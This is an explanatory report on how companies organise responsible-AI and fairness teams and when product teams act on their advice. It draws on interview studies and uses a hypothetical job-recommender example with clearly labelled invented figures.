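# Where companies place responsible-AI and fairness teams, and when product teams act on their advice

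## What responsible-AI and fairness teams do, and where companies put them

A responsible-AI team works to find and reduce harms from its company's AI systems. Companies give such teams many names, including AI ethics, AI governance, and trust and safety. A fairness team is a responsible-AI team, or part of one, that works on unequal treatment of groups of people or unequal results for them. These teams usually examine products owned by a separate product team, the engineers and managers who answer for a product's results and decide what ships. Responsible-AI teams therefore often give advisory feedback, meaning findings or recommendations that the product team may decline. The product team's discretion is its freedom to adopt, postpone, scale back or reject that feedback.

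How much discretion remains depends partly on the responsible-AI team's placement and its formal power, which are easy to confuse. Placement means the team's department, the executive it reports to and its distance from product teams. Formal power is what the company's rules, or the law, allow the team to require.

### A job recommender that shows women fewer well-paid posts

A hypothetical job site shows each user the ten jobs that a model estimates they are most likely to click on. The model learned from past clicks, and women had clicked less often on well-paid jobs, partly because the site seldom showed them any. The model therefore ranks those jobs lower for women, who then see and click on fewer of them, and the next round of training repeats the pattern. This can happen even if no engineer wrote a rule about gender and the model doesn't receive gender as an input, because career breaks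 and past job titles carry some of the same information.

A fairness team would start with measurement, which means finding and quantifying a problem. It might take men and women with similar qualifications and count what share of the jobs recommended to each group pays above £60,000. If the share is 30% for men and 21% for women, women get 0.7 times as much exposure to these jobs as men. Mitigation means changing the product to reduce the problem. Engineers could reweight the training data, drop inputs that stand in for gender, or re-order the final list to keep the ratio above a floor of, say, 0.9. Any of these changes may reduce clicks. The team also can't tell from the ratio alone how low is too low, or how much of the gap comes from the model rather than from what users want.

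Many people could notice the gap, including a user who compares screens with a colleague, a support worker who reads complaints, a journalist, an engineer or a fairness specialist. Far fewer could close it, because that takes access to the ranking code or the training data. The product team has that access unless the model comes from another team. *Accessibility people, you go work on that thing of yours over there* (2025), on disability inclusion in AI products, describes product teams that build features on other teams' models, then argue over who must solve a problem and whether the product's budget or a central one should pay.

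Product managers, who set a product's priorities and schedule, usually decide whether to act on a responsible-AI team's advice. Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 people for *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, most of them ethics workers at technology companies, and found that product managers held the authority over product decisions. But some of the product managers in *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025), mostly at larger and more specialised organisations, took no action on responsible AI because they believed other teams were handling it.

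### What product teams lacked at the start

*Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems* (Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) was the first systematic study of what commercial product teams needed to build fairer systems. The researchers interviewed 35 practitioners from 25 product teams at 10 companies, then surveyed a broader group of 267. Interviewees often said their teams learned of serious fairness problems from customer complaints or bad press. Only 21% of survey respondents said their team gave fairness a lot or a great deal of priority, and 36% said it gave none. Among those who had not found a fairness problem in their products, 80% suspected there might be one.

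Many teams could not have measured the job site's gap because they had no record of individual users' gender or race. One data scientist in automated hiring told Holstein and colleagues that their team had built a tool to guess sex and ethnicity from names and IP addresses, found it unreliable and decided not to use it. Holstein and colleagues had sought out teams whose products had attracted coverage for bias, and warned that people on those teams might be unusually motivated, so ordinary teams at the time may well have had even less to work with.

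Three of the same researchers later contributed to *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), a review of 161 studies published from 2019 to August 2025. It reports that earlier studies described individual advocates improvising, while those from 2023 onward describe specialised roles, established fairness testing and compulsory checklists. Still, more than 120 of the papers mention that companies prioritise other AI development over responsible-AI work. Most of this literature relies on interviews, so the improvement is in what practitioners report. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* notes that the standardised data needed to track progress on fairness over time does not exist.

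### Where the specialists sit

Companies have not converged on one place for these teams. IAPP's *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (2025), from a professional association for privacy and AI governance staff, found no clear best practice. In its spring 2024 survey of more than 670 people, half of AI governance professionals sat in ethics, compliance, privacy or legal teams. A later survey of nearly 500 respondents by McKinsey and Stanford, summarised in MUFG's *AI Weekly* (2026), found that primary responsibility sat mainly in technology, information security and compliance. The results may differ partly because a privacy association mostly reaches privacy staff. "AI governance" also covers security and data protection, so neither survey shows where fairness teams in particular sit.

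A research group knows the most about methods but often the least about products. It reports to a head of research and can spend months studying why rankings trained on clicks disadvantage women in general. It needs the product team's logs to examine the job site's ranking, and an engineer on that team to turn a paper into code that changes it. Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020) interviewed 26 practitioners at 19 organisations in late 2019 for *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, and heard that privacy rules on product data can stop researchers from publishing, which gives them less reason to work on a product's real problems.

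A central policy or ethics office usually reports to a senior executive. It works across products, so it could spot that several of the company's services rank people by predicted clicks, but it relies mostly on product teams for its knowledge of each service. Some central offices have a broad remit. *Making the Right Thing* (2025) describes governance teams that assess proposed uses of AI, staff the projects and check compliance. Others work as internal consultants and depend on product teams finding them. A manager of one such programme told Varanasi and Goyal (2023), in *It is currently hodgepodge*, that some teams arrived with a list of possible harms and some came only because a superior had sent them. Others had been told to find help with responsible AI but did not know that the programme existed.

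Specialists embedded in a product group are in the opposite position. They read the code, attend planning meetings and hear about ranking changes before they go live. But they also report to the manager whose targets those changes are supposed to meet, and depend on that manager for time and a good appraisal. Practitioners in this position told Rakova and colleagues that they often had to express their work in standard product measures, such as clicks or new users, which may not fit it. On the job site, an embedded specialist would be arguing for a fix that lowers the number the company uses to judge the whole group.

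A hub-and-spoke structure is meant to provide both views. *aiSTROM* (2021), a guide to AI strategy, uses the term for AI teams in general, with a central team as the hub and business units as the spokes. In responsible-AI work, the hub is a central office that sets rules, and designated people inside product groups apply them. Many of these people are called champions, and they promote responsible-AI work within their group, often alongside another job. A champion on the job site would know its ranking well and could ask the hub for a test method, but would still answer to the product manager for everything else.

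The arrangement depends on champions having spare time and on everyone understanding their role. Varanasi and Goyal studied people who had taken on this work informally, often without support from a hub. Five of the 23 practitioners they interviewed said that leading it made their working lives harder, and two mentioned giving it up. *An Adaptive Responsible AI Governance Framework for Decentralized Organizations* (2025) looked at semi-independent business units, where unclear roles left people unsure whether, when and how a review applied. Staff there were more likely to use checklists and metrics built into software they already used.

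A legal or compliance unit sees complaints, contracts and letters from regulators, and it reports to the general counsel or a chief compliance officer. Its influence depends on having a legal duty to cite, and its knowledge depends on documents that product teams fill in. Banks use a version of this structure in which a first line of staff builds and uses models and a separate second line checks them for risk. Elsewhere, separation can weaken oversight. *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025) found that compliance teams were often disconnected from operations, which limited their ability to enforce oversight, and that some departments wanted another department to take responsibility for compliance. Only 15% of respondents to the IAPP survey named a siloed governance team as a challenge, though many of them presumably worked in governance and may not be the best judges.

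An outside advisory panel has the least direct view of the company's work. *Human-Centered AI Maturity Model (HCAI-MM)* (2025) describes ethics boards that review projects and make recommendations, some of which include external advisers or representatives of civil society. A board of employees is in effect a central office that meets occasionally. No manager at the company controls outsiders' careers, so they could tell the job site's directors things an employee would hesitate to say. They would still need somebody to show them the figures and somebody inside to carry out their suggestions. Deng and colleagues caution that work by evaluators whom a company funds or commissions is not truly independent, because the company has chosen the assessment and controls its terms.

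### Four degrees of formal power

None of these placements determines what a team can require. If the job site's fairness team has measured the ratio of 0.7, what happens next depends on which of four levels of power the team has.

1. Advice on request. The product manager may ask the fairness team about the ranking, and may equally never ask. If the team reports the gap unprompted, she need not reply.
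2. Compulsory consultation. She must bring the ranking to the team before release and receive its findings. She may then release it with the ratio still at 0.7.
3. Sign-off. The product team may not release the ranking without an approval, which the fairness team can withhold. An executive above both teams may be able to overrule a refusal.
4. A limit imposed by law or a court. A statute, a regulator's rule or a court order requires, for example, a ratio of at least 0.9. Nobody in the company can waive it, including the chief executive.

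The fairness team may have the same size and skills and make the same finding at every step, but the product team goes from having nearly complete discretion to choosing only how to meet the limit.

Most of the evidence on technology companies concerns the weaker degrees of authority. The ethics workers whom Ali and colleagues interviewed relied on persuasion because they lacked the authority they wanted. They wanted leaders to require early reviews and to let them order changes before a launch. In the study by Rakova and colleagues, most practitioners hoped for an ideal future with compulsory reviews before release. At a workshop the researchers ran afterwards, several groups asked for the power to veto an AI system regardless of other considerations. Later studies in the review by Deng and colleagues describe compulsory checklists and internal audits, and some leading firms that require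 AI tools to meet risk thresholds before deployment. The same review finds that formal review boards are relatively rare and often lack clear authority, resources or a place in the development process. These studies do not establish how many fairness teams can stop a release.

Two teams in the same department can have different degrees of power. Suppose the job site's legal department contains a privacy group and a fairness group, both under the general counsel. Because of data-protection law, the company's release procedure blocks any new use of personal data until a privacy lawyer approves it. The procedure has no equivalent step for fairness, so the fairness group sends a memo. An organisation chart would show the two groups side by side. One has to read the release procedure and find out who may overrule whom to learn how much power each has. Many governance staff could not point to such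 a document. In the IAPP survey, 44% said the lack of a clear mandate was a challenge in reporting on AI governance, and 35% said a lack of senior representation was a challenge in delivering it.

One team's power can also vary from case to case. A fairness team might have sign-off over new features but only advise on systems already running. The job recommender retrains on new clicks every week. If the company doesn't count those updates as releases, the ratio could fall from 0.9 to 0.7 without anyone needing approval.

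A fairness team's written powers may also differ from what happens in practice. Scholars of organisations use "decoupling" to mean a gap between an organisation's stated policies or structures and what it does, and Ali and colleagues distinguish two forms. In the first, people do not follow the policy, as when the job site requires a fairness review of every launch but busy teams skip it. In the second, everybody follows the policy but the outcome hardly changes. The product team completes the review and the fairness team files it, but women still see 21 well-paid posts in every hundred, while men see 30.

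## How recommender-system engineers decide which fairness advice to follow

A recommender system chooses what to show each user from a collection too large to browse, such as videos, posts, products or, on the hypothetical job site, vacancies. The engineers who build these systems can change them directly, but a fairness team usually can't. For *Fairness-in-the-Workflow*, Yan, Harvey and colleagues (2025) interviewed 11 of these engineers about their ordinary work and how fairness fitted into it.

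The paper appeared in 2025, but the interviews took place over three weeks in 2022, and practice has changed since then. Deng and colleagues report that in studies from 2024 and 2025, many teams looked for bias while still deciding what problem a model should solve, much earlier in the process than the 11 engineers usually heard from a fairness team.

The engineers worked at seven companies, each with more than a billion customers a year. They had three to twelve years' experience, and nine also did research. Each interview began with open questions about a recent project. The researchers raised fairness only later, to see how central it was to the engineers' own account of the job.

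### From stored data to live users

The engineers described an offline phase, in which they work on stored data and no user sees the result, followed by an online phase with real users.

The engineers start by asking a data team for the records they need, which on the job site would be past clicks, searches and job histories. The data team settles technical matters such as how to collect and clean the records. The legal team reviews the request and decides which data the engineers may have, so it influences the work before a model exists.

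Next the engineers build models and check them offline against a performance measure, such as how well a model predicts past clicks. All 11 spent more than half their working time on this work. They also looked for bias at this stage, mostly without help. They started with a list of biases they suspected from earlier projects, ran measures they had used before, and then searched by hand for results that looked odd.

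The model then goes into online testing, where real people use it and their clicks become new data. At this stage the fairness team, which every participant's company had, audits the model and sends the engineers feedback. The engineers consider this feedback alongside complaints and data from users before fully releasing the model, and they keep watching for reports of bias afterward.

On the job site, this order would mean that the legal team approved the data, and the engineers tuned the ranking and showed it to live users, before the fairness team reported that women saw 0.7 times as many well-paid posts as men. By then, the people receiving the report would think they had nearly finished.

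### What engineers do with a recommendation

Most of the engineers in Yan and colleagues' study said they could choose whether to adopt the fairness team's feedback. They knew their time was limited, and tried to weigh how much a fairness problem mattered against the work of fixing it.

Suppose a job site's fairness team makes two recommendations. The first is to remove a feature (a model input) that counts the months since a user last worked, because it pushes people returning from a career break towards worse-paid jobs. The second is to rebuild the training data so that it counts only the jobs each user had a chance to see. At present, the model treats a woman who never clicked on a well-paid job as uninterested, even if the site never showed her one.

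| Invented figures | Remove one feature | Rebuild the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering days | 2 | 60 |
| Women affected | 40,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Women affected per engineering day | 20,000 | about 33,000 |
| Ratio after the change | 0.72 | 0.90 |

An engineer who divided impact by effort would choose the rebuild. But suppose the product team has five engineers who each work 230 days a year and spend 5% of that time on fairness, for a total of 57.5 days. The rebuild would take slightly more than that, whereas removing the feature would take one person two days. The team might well remove the feature this week and put off the rebuild.

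A team that chose this way would rank recommendations by effort alone, and would put off the rebuild even if it helped 20 million women. Yan and colleagues similarly suspected that engineers were solving easy issues while neglecting others that might be more serious, although they did not count either kind.

In the table, "impact" means the number of women who would see different jobs, but one engineer used it to mean improvement in the metrics the company cares about most. The engineer was explaining why fairness got such a small share of their time, and said that from the organisation's point of view, "prioritizing efforts on improving 'important' metrics brings more impact". By that measure, the rebuild could count as a loss if it reduced clicks, even if it helped two million women.

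Even an engineer who thinks only about users has to guess how much harm a system does. Another participant said the negative effects of a platform they used to work on were not so bad, and that there was no incentive to spend half their time removing bias from it. The engineer may have been right, but the people making this judgement had little time to investigate, and a fairness team with better figures might have disagreed.

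### Stated reasons and actual decisions

These findings all rely on the engineers' own accounts of what they do. The published interview guide includes questions about time, barriers and a recent occasion when improving fairness failed or was extremely difficult, but none about which recommendations the engineers had received and which they had adopted. Follow-up questions may have covered this. However, the study reports no adoption rate, so it can't show whether engineers adopted advice more often when it took less work.

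Effort is also a respectable reason for rejecting advice, so an engineer who ignored a recommendation because it threatened a bonus or seemed silly might well tell an interviewer that it would have taken too long. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have described their workplaces as better or worse than they were. Some participants also worried about disclosing company secrets, so the researchers let people choose written notes instead of a recording.

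Nobody from a fairness team took part, so only the engineers' side of each dispute is available. A fairness specialist might say that the engineers had exaggerated the cost, or that the specialist had raised the same problem months earlier and heard nothing. The sample of 11 people is small even for this field, where the interview studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed averaged 27 participants. Because those 11 people worked at seven companies, it is also hard to separate a company's rules from one engineer's habits. The researchers found participants through social media, direct emails and referrals, and people who agree to discuss fairness for an hour may care about it more than their colleagues do.

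The finding that engineers may decline fairness advice is better supported than the finding about how they decide. Whether they may decline it is a simple fact about their job, and most participants gave the same answer. That they weigh effort against impact is plausible and fits the other things they said, but it is some engineers' own explanation of their behaviour.

### Why advice can look expensive

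Nine of the engineers said they spent roughly 5% of their working time on fairness, or two hours of a 40-hour week, and the other two said up to 10%. With so little time, a task that takes several days is a large commitment. They spent this little even though every participant was explicitly required to investigate bias in their models and had a personal interest in doing so. Seven said more time would be helpful but were neutral about spending it, and only two thought they should spend much more.

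The engineers also had to keep their systems running. One described taking turns on call for emergencies that their model caused in the live product. They worried mainly about uptime, the share of time the system works, and did not see a fairness problem as a comparable emergency. Someone would respond at three in the morning if the job site's recommendations stopped loading, but an overnight drop in the fairness ratio from 0.9 to 0.7 would wait, perhaps for months.

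One engineer said that feedback from fairness teams sometimes referred to earlier versions of the system's design. On the job site, for example, the fairness team might spend three weeks testing one version of the ranking while the engineers replaced it twice. Someone would then have to check whether the gap still existed before estimating the cost of closing it. Yan and colleagues suggest that fairness teams may have too many projects to keep up with each one, but their study included no fairness staff.

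Unfamiliar terms made more work for engineers. One with seven years' experience had to ask for an explanation of a comment about "inductive bias from recommender systems". In machine learning, "inductive bias" ordinarily refers to the assumptions that let a model generalise beyond its training examples, not to prejudice. The engineer may not have known this meaning, or the fairness team may have meant something else. Another participant did not know some of the terms used by colleagues from psychology and communication.

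Deng and colleagues found across many studies that technical staff often lack training in presenting the results of a fairness audit to non-technical colleagues, while people from ethics, law and design struggle to turn principles into guidance an engineer can use. An engineer in Yan and colleagues' study wanted to know why a particular aspect of their model might introduce bias. Without that explanation, an engineer has to diagnose the problem first, which can take longer than fixing it.

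Some problems seemed impossible to fix. One participant said the difficulty was sometimes "fundamentally unsolvable" because it lay in the deep-learning model itself, and another described feedback they agreed with but could not act on. Seven participants hesitated to change deep-learning models because they did not fully understand them and feared adding new biases while removing old ones. They preferred to fix the data, partly because the data team could help. But when asked, all 11 participants said that solutions within the model also existed. The problems engineers call unsolvable may therefore include both some that nobody knows how to fix and some that an engineer is afraid to attempt in two hours a week.

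Fairness advice is even harder to follow when there are many groups. The job site's ratio compares only men with women, but one engineer spoke of thousands of groups and called it nearly impossible to treat them all alike. Two genders, ten age bands, 50 regions and 20 occupations make 20,000 combinations, many of which have too few users to measure anything. Recommender systems also serve the people who supply their content, such as employers on the job site. Showing women more well-paid vacancies might leave some employers with fewer views. Participants had no standard procedure for deciding such trade-offs, so they had to make a separate case for each decision.

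About half of the engineers also had trouble reusing fairness measures that colleagues had built, because they could find the code but no explanation of what it was for or when it applied. By the end of a project, engineers had typically written more than five new measures. Following a recommendation to check the ranking for women over 50 could therefore mean inventing and testing a measure that a colleague had already written.

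The engineers still spoke well of the fairness specialists, and one praised them for pointing out pitfalls early. This praise seems to conflict with the complaints about lateness, which suggests that the timing varied from project to project.

### Why the legal team gets a different response

The same engineers did not describe weighing whether to follow the legal team's answers. One said, "If they said no, then it is a clear No," and added that the engineers knew the reasons and risks behind the decision. Another found the legal guidelines very clear compared with fairness guidelines, "which we don't really have". A third wanted the fairness team to provide guidelines as clear as the legal team's.

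The legal and fairness teams differ in several ways at once. The legal team answers a narrow question about whether engineers may use certain data for a certain purpose. It answers before they have built anything on that data, so a refusal doesn't undo any of their work, and the law backs its answer. The fairness team usually comments on a working model and asks for changes to it, and engineers face no comparable penalty if they decline. The study includes no legal team that arrived late and no fairness team that gave a binding refusal at the start, so it can't show which of these differences leads engineers to comply, or whether they would follow fairness advice more often if it came earlier and in plainer language.

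Participants divided bias into two kinds. Some bias breaks an established rule, such as discrimination against candidates of certain races. Their companies had automated tools for finding this kind, and the engineers used them with relative ease. Other bias depends on the content and the setting. The engineers found this kind much harder to work on because they had only a vague goal, such as protecting content creators. A clear rule seems to help even when the subject is fairness, although legal risk probably explains why companies built tools for the clear cases.

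Better writing can make fairness advice only so clear. A privacy rule can bar engineers from using a certain field, and anyone can check whether they have used it. A fairness rule for the job site has to specify which groups to compare, how large a gap to tolerate and who bears the burden of closing it. Yan and colleagues note a tension between wanting fairness rules that work like privacy rules and being able to put such rules into practice. A fairness team could still explain its reasons, test the current version and name the exact change it wants.

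The legal team's clear refusal can also make the fairness team's advice harder to follow. Seven participants said they did not receive sensitive information such as race, gender and employment. Withholding it protects users, but an engineer on the job site would have to ask another team to measure the gap or use an indirect measure. Either takes time, so the fairness team's recommendation then seems less worthwhile to the engineer than it did to the people who wrote it.

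### Whether late advice costs more

The effort a recommendation requires may depend partly on when engineers receive it. In the invented case, the 60 days for rebuilding the training data might consist of 20 days on the data, 25 on retraining and retuning the model, and 15 on repeating the tests. If the fairness team had raised the problem while the engineers were first preparing the data, they would have had to train and test a model anyway. The extra work would have fallen by two-thirds, to 20 days, and each day would have helped 100,000 women instead of 33,000.

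Yan and colleagues similarly suggest that earlier support from fairness teams might have exposed hidden biases when changes were easier to make. One engineer thought early involvement would have led to a closer working relationship, and another complained about feedback on old versions, but neither compared the effort of making changes early and late. The ethics workers whom Ali and colleagues interviewed also wanted early reviews. People on both sides therefore favour this remedy, but their agreement is weak evidence that late reviews caused the problem.

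Many software engineers would readily accept the argument, because they learn that a mistake becomes much harder to fix the longer it stays in a system. Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016) tested this belief in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* They traced many of the popular citations for it to a single 1981 book, whose figures came from large systems of the 1970s. They then examined 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014, in which developers had logged when each defect entered the product, when they removed it and how long they worked on it.

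The researchers found no consistent or substantial increase in resolution time when mistakes were fixed later. A mistake in the requirements took a median of 13 minutes to resolve if developers caught it in the first review and 24 minutes if it remained until the system test, but the times varied so much that this difference was not statistically significant. Delay clearly mattered in only one comparison, where the work took three times as long, whereas the classic chart for large projects showed a hundredfold rise before delivery.

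This result weakens the idea that late changes always cost more, but it is limited evidence about fairness advice. The projects were mostly small, with medians of six people per team and about two months in length. About a quarter of the defects were in documentation. The records also stop before delivery, while the fairness teams in Yan and colleagues' study usually gave feedback after real users had started using the model. Workshop participants from Toshiba and IBM had earlier reported that defects in large projects cost more than 100 times as much to fix after delivery as early on, but Menzies and colleagues could not check those figures because the raw data were unavailable.

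Fairness requests also differ in kind from bug fixes, which make a product do what its designers intended. The job site's ranking already does that, since it predicts clicks quite well. The fairness team is asking the engineers to change what the model learns from, and possibly what it optimizes for. Such a change can affect every later step, so making it late probably causes more rework than fixing a faulty line of code late. Nobody in these studies has measured how much more.

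Early involvement would not remove all the effort either. Some unfairness appears only when people use the system. On the job site, the loop between rankings and clicks could turn a small gap in the first week into a large one by the tenth. One engineer said they needed a model first and then had to keep correcting it with new data from users. A fairness specialist at the first planning meeting could warn about this loop but could not measure it. Engineers would also still face the thousands of groups, the hard-to-interpret models and, unless managers changed it, the two-hour week.

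Effort therefore seems to discourage engineers from following fairness advice, whenever it arrives, if the problem emerges in live use or they don't know how to fix it. When the advice is to change the data or a model's goal, much of the effort may be needed only because the request came late. Earlier reviews would add work for fairness teams that may already be overstretched, because they would have to examine projects that the company later abandons.

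A company could use its own records to find out how much timing matters. Yan and colleagues propose tracking fairness issues the way engineers track software bugs. If each entry included the date of the advice, the stage of the project, the estimated days of work, the number of people affected and the decision, the company could compare similar advice given early and late. It could also randomly assign the fairness team to some projects at the data stage and to others at online testing. Controlled experiments are rare in this field; Deng and colleagues found only two among 161 studies.

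## How ethics specialists try to influence products they do not own

*Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) draws on interviews with people who give fairness advice, whereas Yan and colleagues heard only from engineers who receive it. The 26 participants, interviewed between February and July 2023, were US professionals who worked, or had recently worked, on AI ethics at eight technology companies. Half came from social media companies and half from companies that mainly sell to other businesses. Most were engineers or product managers. The study excluded legal and policy staff, as well as people who did research without trying to change a product.

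### Why measurement came easier than mitigation

These specialists had far more control over measuring problems than over mitigating them. They could talk at length about finding problems and building metrics, but they often admitted that they didn't know much about what product teams decided afterwards.

Ahlawat and colleagues attribute the difference to conflict. Calculating that women see 0.7 times as many well-paid posts as men doesn't change the job site's ranking, so it doesn't hurt anyone's click target. Raising the ratio to 0.9 means changing the ranking, which the product manager is responsible for. Mitigation also needs a manager who will give up an engineer's time, whereas specialists who have the logs can calculate the ratio themselves.

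Measurements are also easier to reuse across products than mitigations. Ethics teams would try a metric on one product, check that it was useful and then build it into software that every product team used. Some mitigations spread the same way, such as filters for harmful content that any product team could add. Product teams may have accepted these filters because they leave the underlying model unchanged. But to fix the job site's ranking, someone would have to design a mitigation for that specific model.

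Many participants did not seem to mind leaving the decision to others. They saw their job as giving product teams accurate analysis, and thought they lacked the background to settle trade-offs. One was frustrated that product teams compromised on ethics to move faster, but still thought product managers should decide, because a model also has to help users and be affordable to run. Participants may have convinced themselves that they didn't want authority because they had none, but interviews can't show whether they did.

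### A fairness metric that a product team can ignore

One participant's ethics team had built a fairness metric into the company's A/B testing platform. This internal software randomly splits users into two groups, gives one the current version of a product and the other a changed version, and displays the results for the company to compare. Because the split is random, a large enough difference between the groups probably comes from the change.

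The job site's product team might test a new ranking and see this:

| Invented figures | Current ranking (A) | New ranking (B) |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks per 100 recommendations | 5.0 | 5.2 |
| Men's recommendations above £60,000 | 30% | 31% |
| Women's recommendations above £60,000 | 24% | 22% |
| Women's share divided by men's | 0.80 | 0.71 |

One participant told Ahlawat and colleagues about a metric: "getting it included is one thing, having people take action on it is another". Suppose a test shows that version B of a product raises clicks by 4% and lowers the fairness ratio by 0.09. The engineers whom Yan and colleagues interviewed complained that advice came late and that feedback was about old versions, but this ratio arrives with the click data and describes the version under test. The product manager still launches version B, because her quarterly target is for clicks, the company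 has set no minimum for the ratio, and she needs nobody's approval.

A manager may have a decent reason for ignoring one bad result, since it could be a false alarm. A team that watches 20 unrelated metrics, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, has about a 64% chance of at least one in any test. A pattern over many tests would be harder to excuse. Ahlawat and colleagues suggest counting how often a metric crosses a threshold and the company approves the update anyway. If 12 of the versions the job site tested in a quarter pushed the ratio below 0.8 and managers launched ten of them, they would have overridden the metric 83% of the time.

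The company would first have to choose a fairness threshold, and specialists often can't supply one. When a participant in the study by Ali and colleagues recommended fairness toolkits to engineers, the engineers asked whether the target was 80% or 85%. Often neither the law nor the research specified a target.

The metric is an example of a form of decoupling in which everyone follows the procedure but the outcome hardly changes. Drawing on earlier research into organisations, Ali and colleagues expected this form to be common in AI ethics because the results of ethics work are hard to measure. The only evidence from the A/B platform, though, is one person's remark, with no count of tests or launches. It shows that product teams could ignore the metric, but not how often they did.

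### What keeps a finding from changing the product

The most obvious obstacle was specialists' lack of authority over the product. One applied scientist who joined a major project three months before launch was told, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think," even though the company had well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures. Such procedures did give specialists more power in negotiations. When a company required an ethics review before release, reviewers could insist on essential changes immediately and leave slower ones for a later version.

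Specialists also had to argue about harms that might never happen. A product manager can forecast revenue from a feature, but a specialist can rarely say how many people it will hurt, and if the company prevents the harm, there is nothing to count. One participant said that a warning was "not the same as saying this can contribute 20%" to the main goal by a certain date. Ali and colleagues interviewed an intern whose team had to prove that a social platform would lose more money by leaving its product alone than by slowing down some users' activity, and the intern never saw evidence that concrete.

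Deadlines were another obstacle. Product teams planned in periods of two weeks to three months, and most thought about ethics near the end. One specialist had adapted by recommending fixes that a team could apply that late, and spent less time asking for new data. Last-minute fixes can be crude. Before some public demonstrations, one company blocked a list of words across all its products, which broke other systems. On the job site, the equivalent might be a rule that puts two well-paid posts in every woman's top ten. This would raise the ratio, but the model would still predict that women don't want those jobs.

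Some product teams restricted specialists' access, which made even measurement harder. One team didn't give specialists a way to test the system as users would experience it, so the specialists wrote scripts to collect its outputs from outside. In another case, nobody fully understood a model because its developers had left without documenting it.

Product teams also claimed to know better. They had built the systems and resented outsiders telling them what was right for their platform. Some made ethics decisions without consulting the specialists, who occasionally had to redo the work. In one dispute over a generative AI product, the ethics team wanted to restrict some sensitive inputs and outputs because people might misuse them. The product team considered these a selling point and kept them, but accepted more cautious recommendations for other parts of the system.

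Specialists could not compel product teams to work with them, so they spent a lot of time looking for willing ones. They tended to work with people who had a personal interest in fairness and some time to spare, and participants in the study by Ali and colleagues sometimes gave up on indifferent teams. A company that relies on this approach will examine the products whose managers already care about fairness. One director who spoke to Ali and colleagues had never consulted the fairness team and said that such issues rarely surfaced at a well-managed company, although academics had repeatedly criticised the director's part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms. Specialists also can't persuade managers who don't know they exist. Ali and colleagues contacted ten product managers they knew at large technology firms, and of the six who replied, only one had heard of a responsible-AI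 team at their company. That sample is too small to show how common the problem is.

### Three arguments that worked

Participants told Ahlawat and colleagues that they got furthest when they presented an ethical problem as a matter of regulation, product quality or crisis.

Citing regulation was the most effective tactic. Specialists warned of lawsuits and upcoming laws, and some companies had set up teams to document models or reduce unfairness in advert delivery because legislation demanded it. One participant advised using the legal department as the arbitrator, since a single lawyer who said that regulation required a change could override any number of unhappy executives. The lawyer's statement turns the specialist's advice into a requirement, so the specialist no longer has to persuade the product team, which responds much as the engineers in the previous section responded to a legal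 refusal.

This argument leaves out whatever the law doesn't cover. On the job site, a law against sex discrimination might help women but do nothing for people ranked lower because they spent a year unemployed. One participant's team had worked on transparency and explaining models to users until the company moved it to compliance. The participant felt that the team now served the business instead of the people using the products.

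Even where a law applies, companies can weaken it by deciding what it means. Ahlawat and colleagues describe how this happens, drawing on Lauren Edelman's research on employment discrimination and Ari Waldman's on privacy. A legislature passes a vague rule, and company staff interpret it in a way that suits the company. The company then sets up a procedure or an office to show that it complies. Regulators and judges start to treat having the procedure as evidence of compliance, and eventually as compliance itself. If a law only told the job site to "assess" its ranking for bias, the site could end up satisfying it by filling out a form, regardless of the ratio the product team reported.

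Specialists who make the quality argument present unfairness as a product defect. If qualified women find no suitable vacancies on a job site, for example, the site is working badly and they may leave. One specialist whom Ali and colleagues interviewed rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with product teams and instead offered to help them make a better product. Some specialists used this argument as a tactic, but others sincerely equated ethical AI with a product that works well for everyone. The latter may often be right, since another interviewee frequently met engineers who feared that ethics work would make their models less accurate, but had not found that it did.

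Quality arguments work less well for small groups. Suppose 1% of the job site's users are blind and a change would make them click 20% more often. Total clicks would rise by only about 0.2%, which a manager could easily dismiss. When an engineer working on a social media platform proposed promoting local content to encourage civic engagement, the product team objected that such a small amount of content wouldn't advance its main goals.

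The argument also fails when making a product fairer hurts its results. One product manager who worked on fairness told Ahlawat and colleagues that if a problem carried no legal risk in the near or medium term, and fixing it would badly hurt the product's results, "there's just virtually no way to get that work on the road today". Pleasing users can also conflict with a wider social good. At one platform, executives wanted to reduce all civic and political content to make the product more entertaining, and specialists had to point out that some of it was valuable.

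During crises such as elections, public unrest or a wave of bad press, product teams briefly let specialists make changes that the teams would normally have resisted. The effects sometimes lasted. One engineer's fix for sensitive content during high-risk periods led to a broader project on sensitive content. Practitioners in the study by Rakova and colleagues also tried to create similar pressure before a crisis happened, by asking in meetings what would follow if ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, found out. One circulated screenshots of an algorithm's worst results among influential colleagues.

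But a crisis happens only if somebody outside the company notices the problem. The job site's users each see only their own ten recommendations, so the gap could last for years without anyone posting a screenshot that embarrasses the company. A crisis also usually comes after people have been harmed. Participants at different companies said that people inside the companies had known about some of the generative AI problems in the news before release, but that the companies had not made fixing them a priority.

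Some problems fit none of the three arguments. The job site's ranking might steer people who left school at 16 towards short contracts, and the country might have no law against it. If the fix would reduce clicks and no journalist has noticed the problem, a specialist can appeal to little except the product manager's conscience. Ahlawat and colleagues call the result "minimum viable ethics", after the minimum viable product, the simplest version of a product that a company can usefully release.

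The specialists themselves judged which arguments had worked, and they may remember their successes better than their failures. None of these researchers tried different arguments on similar product teams, although the next section describes a trial of persuasion through stories.

### Using other people's meetings and forms

Much of the specialists' work was less confrontational than this. For *Investigating Practices and Opportunities for Cross-functional Collaboration around AI Fairness in Industry*, Deng, Yildirim and colleagues (2023) interviewed 17 practitioners, then held five workshops with 12, including six of the interviewees. The 23 participants came from 17 companies, and all had worked on fairness with colleagues in other roles.

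They put a lot of effort into what the researchers call bridging, which means helping people from different professions understand one another. Data scientists tended to examine a model's outputs, while designers and product managers thought about what customers would experience. One product manager brought them together by turning regular team meetings into joint evaluations of the model's false positives and false negatives for each use. On the job site, a false positive would be a recommendation that doesn't suit the user, and a false negative would be a suitable job that the model left out. An engineer might find equal error rates reassuring until a designer pointed out that missing a suitable job hurts the user far more than scrolling past a bad one.

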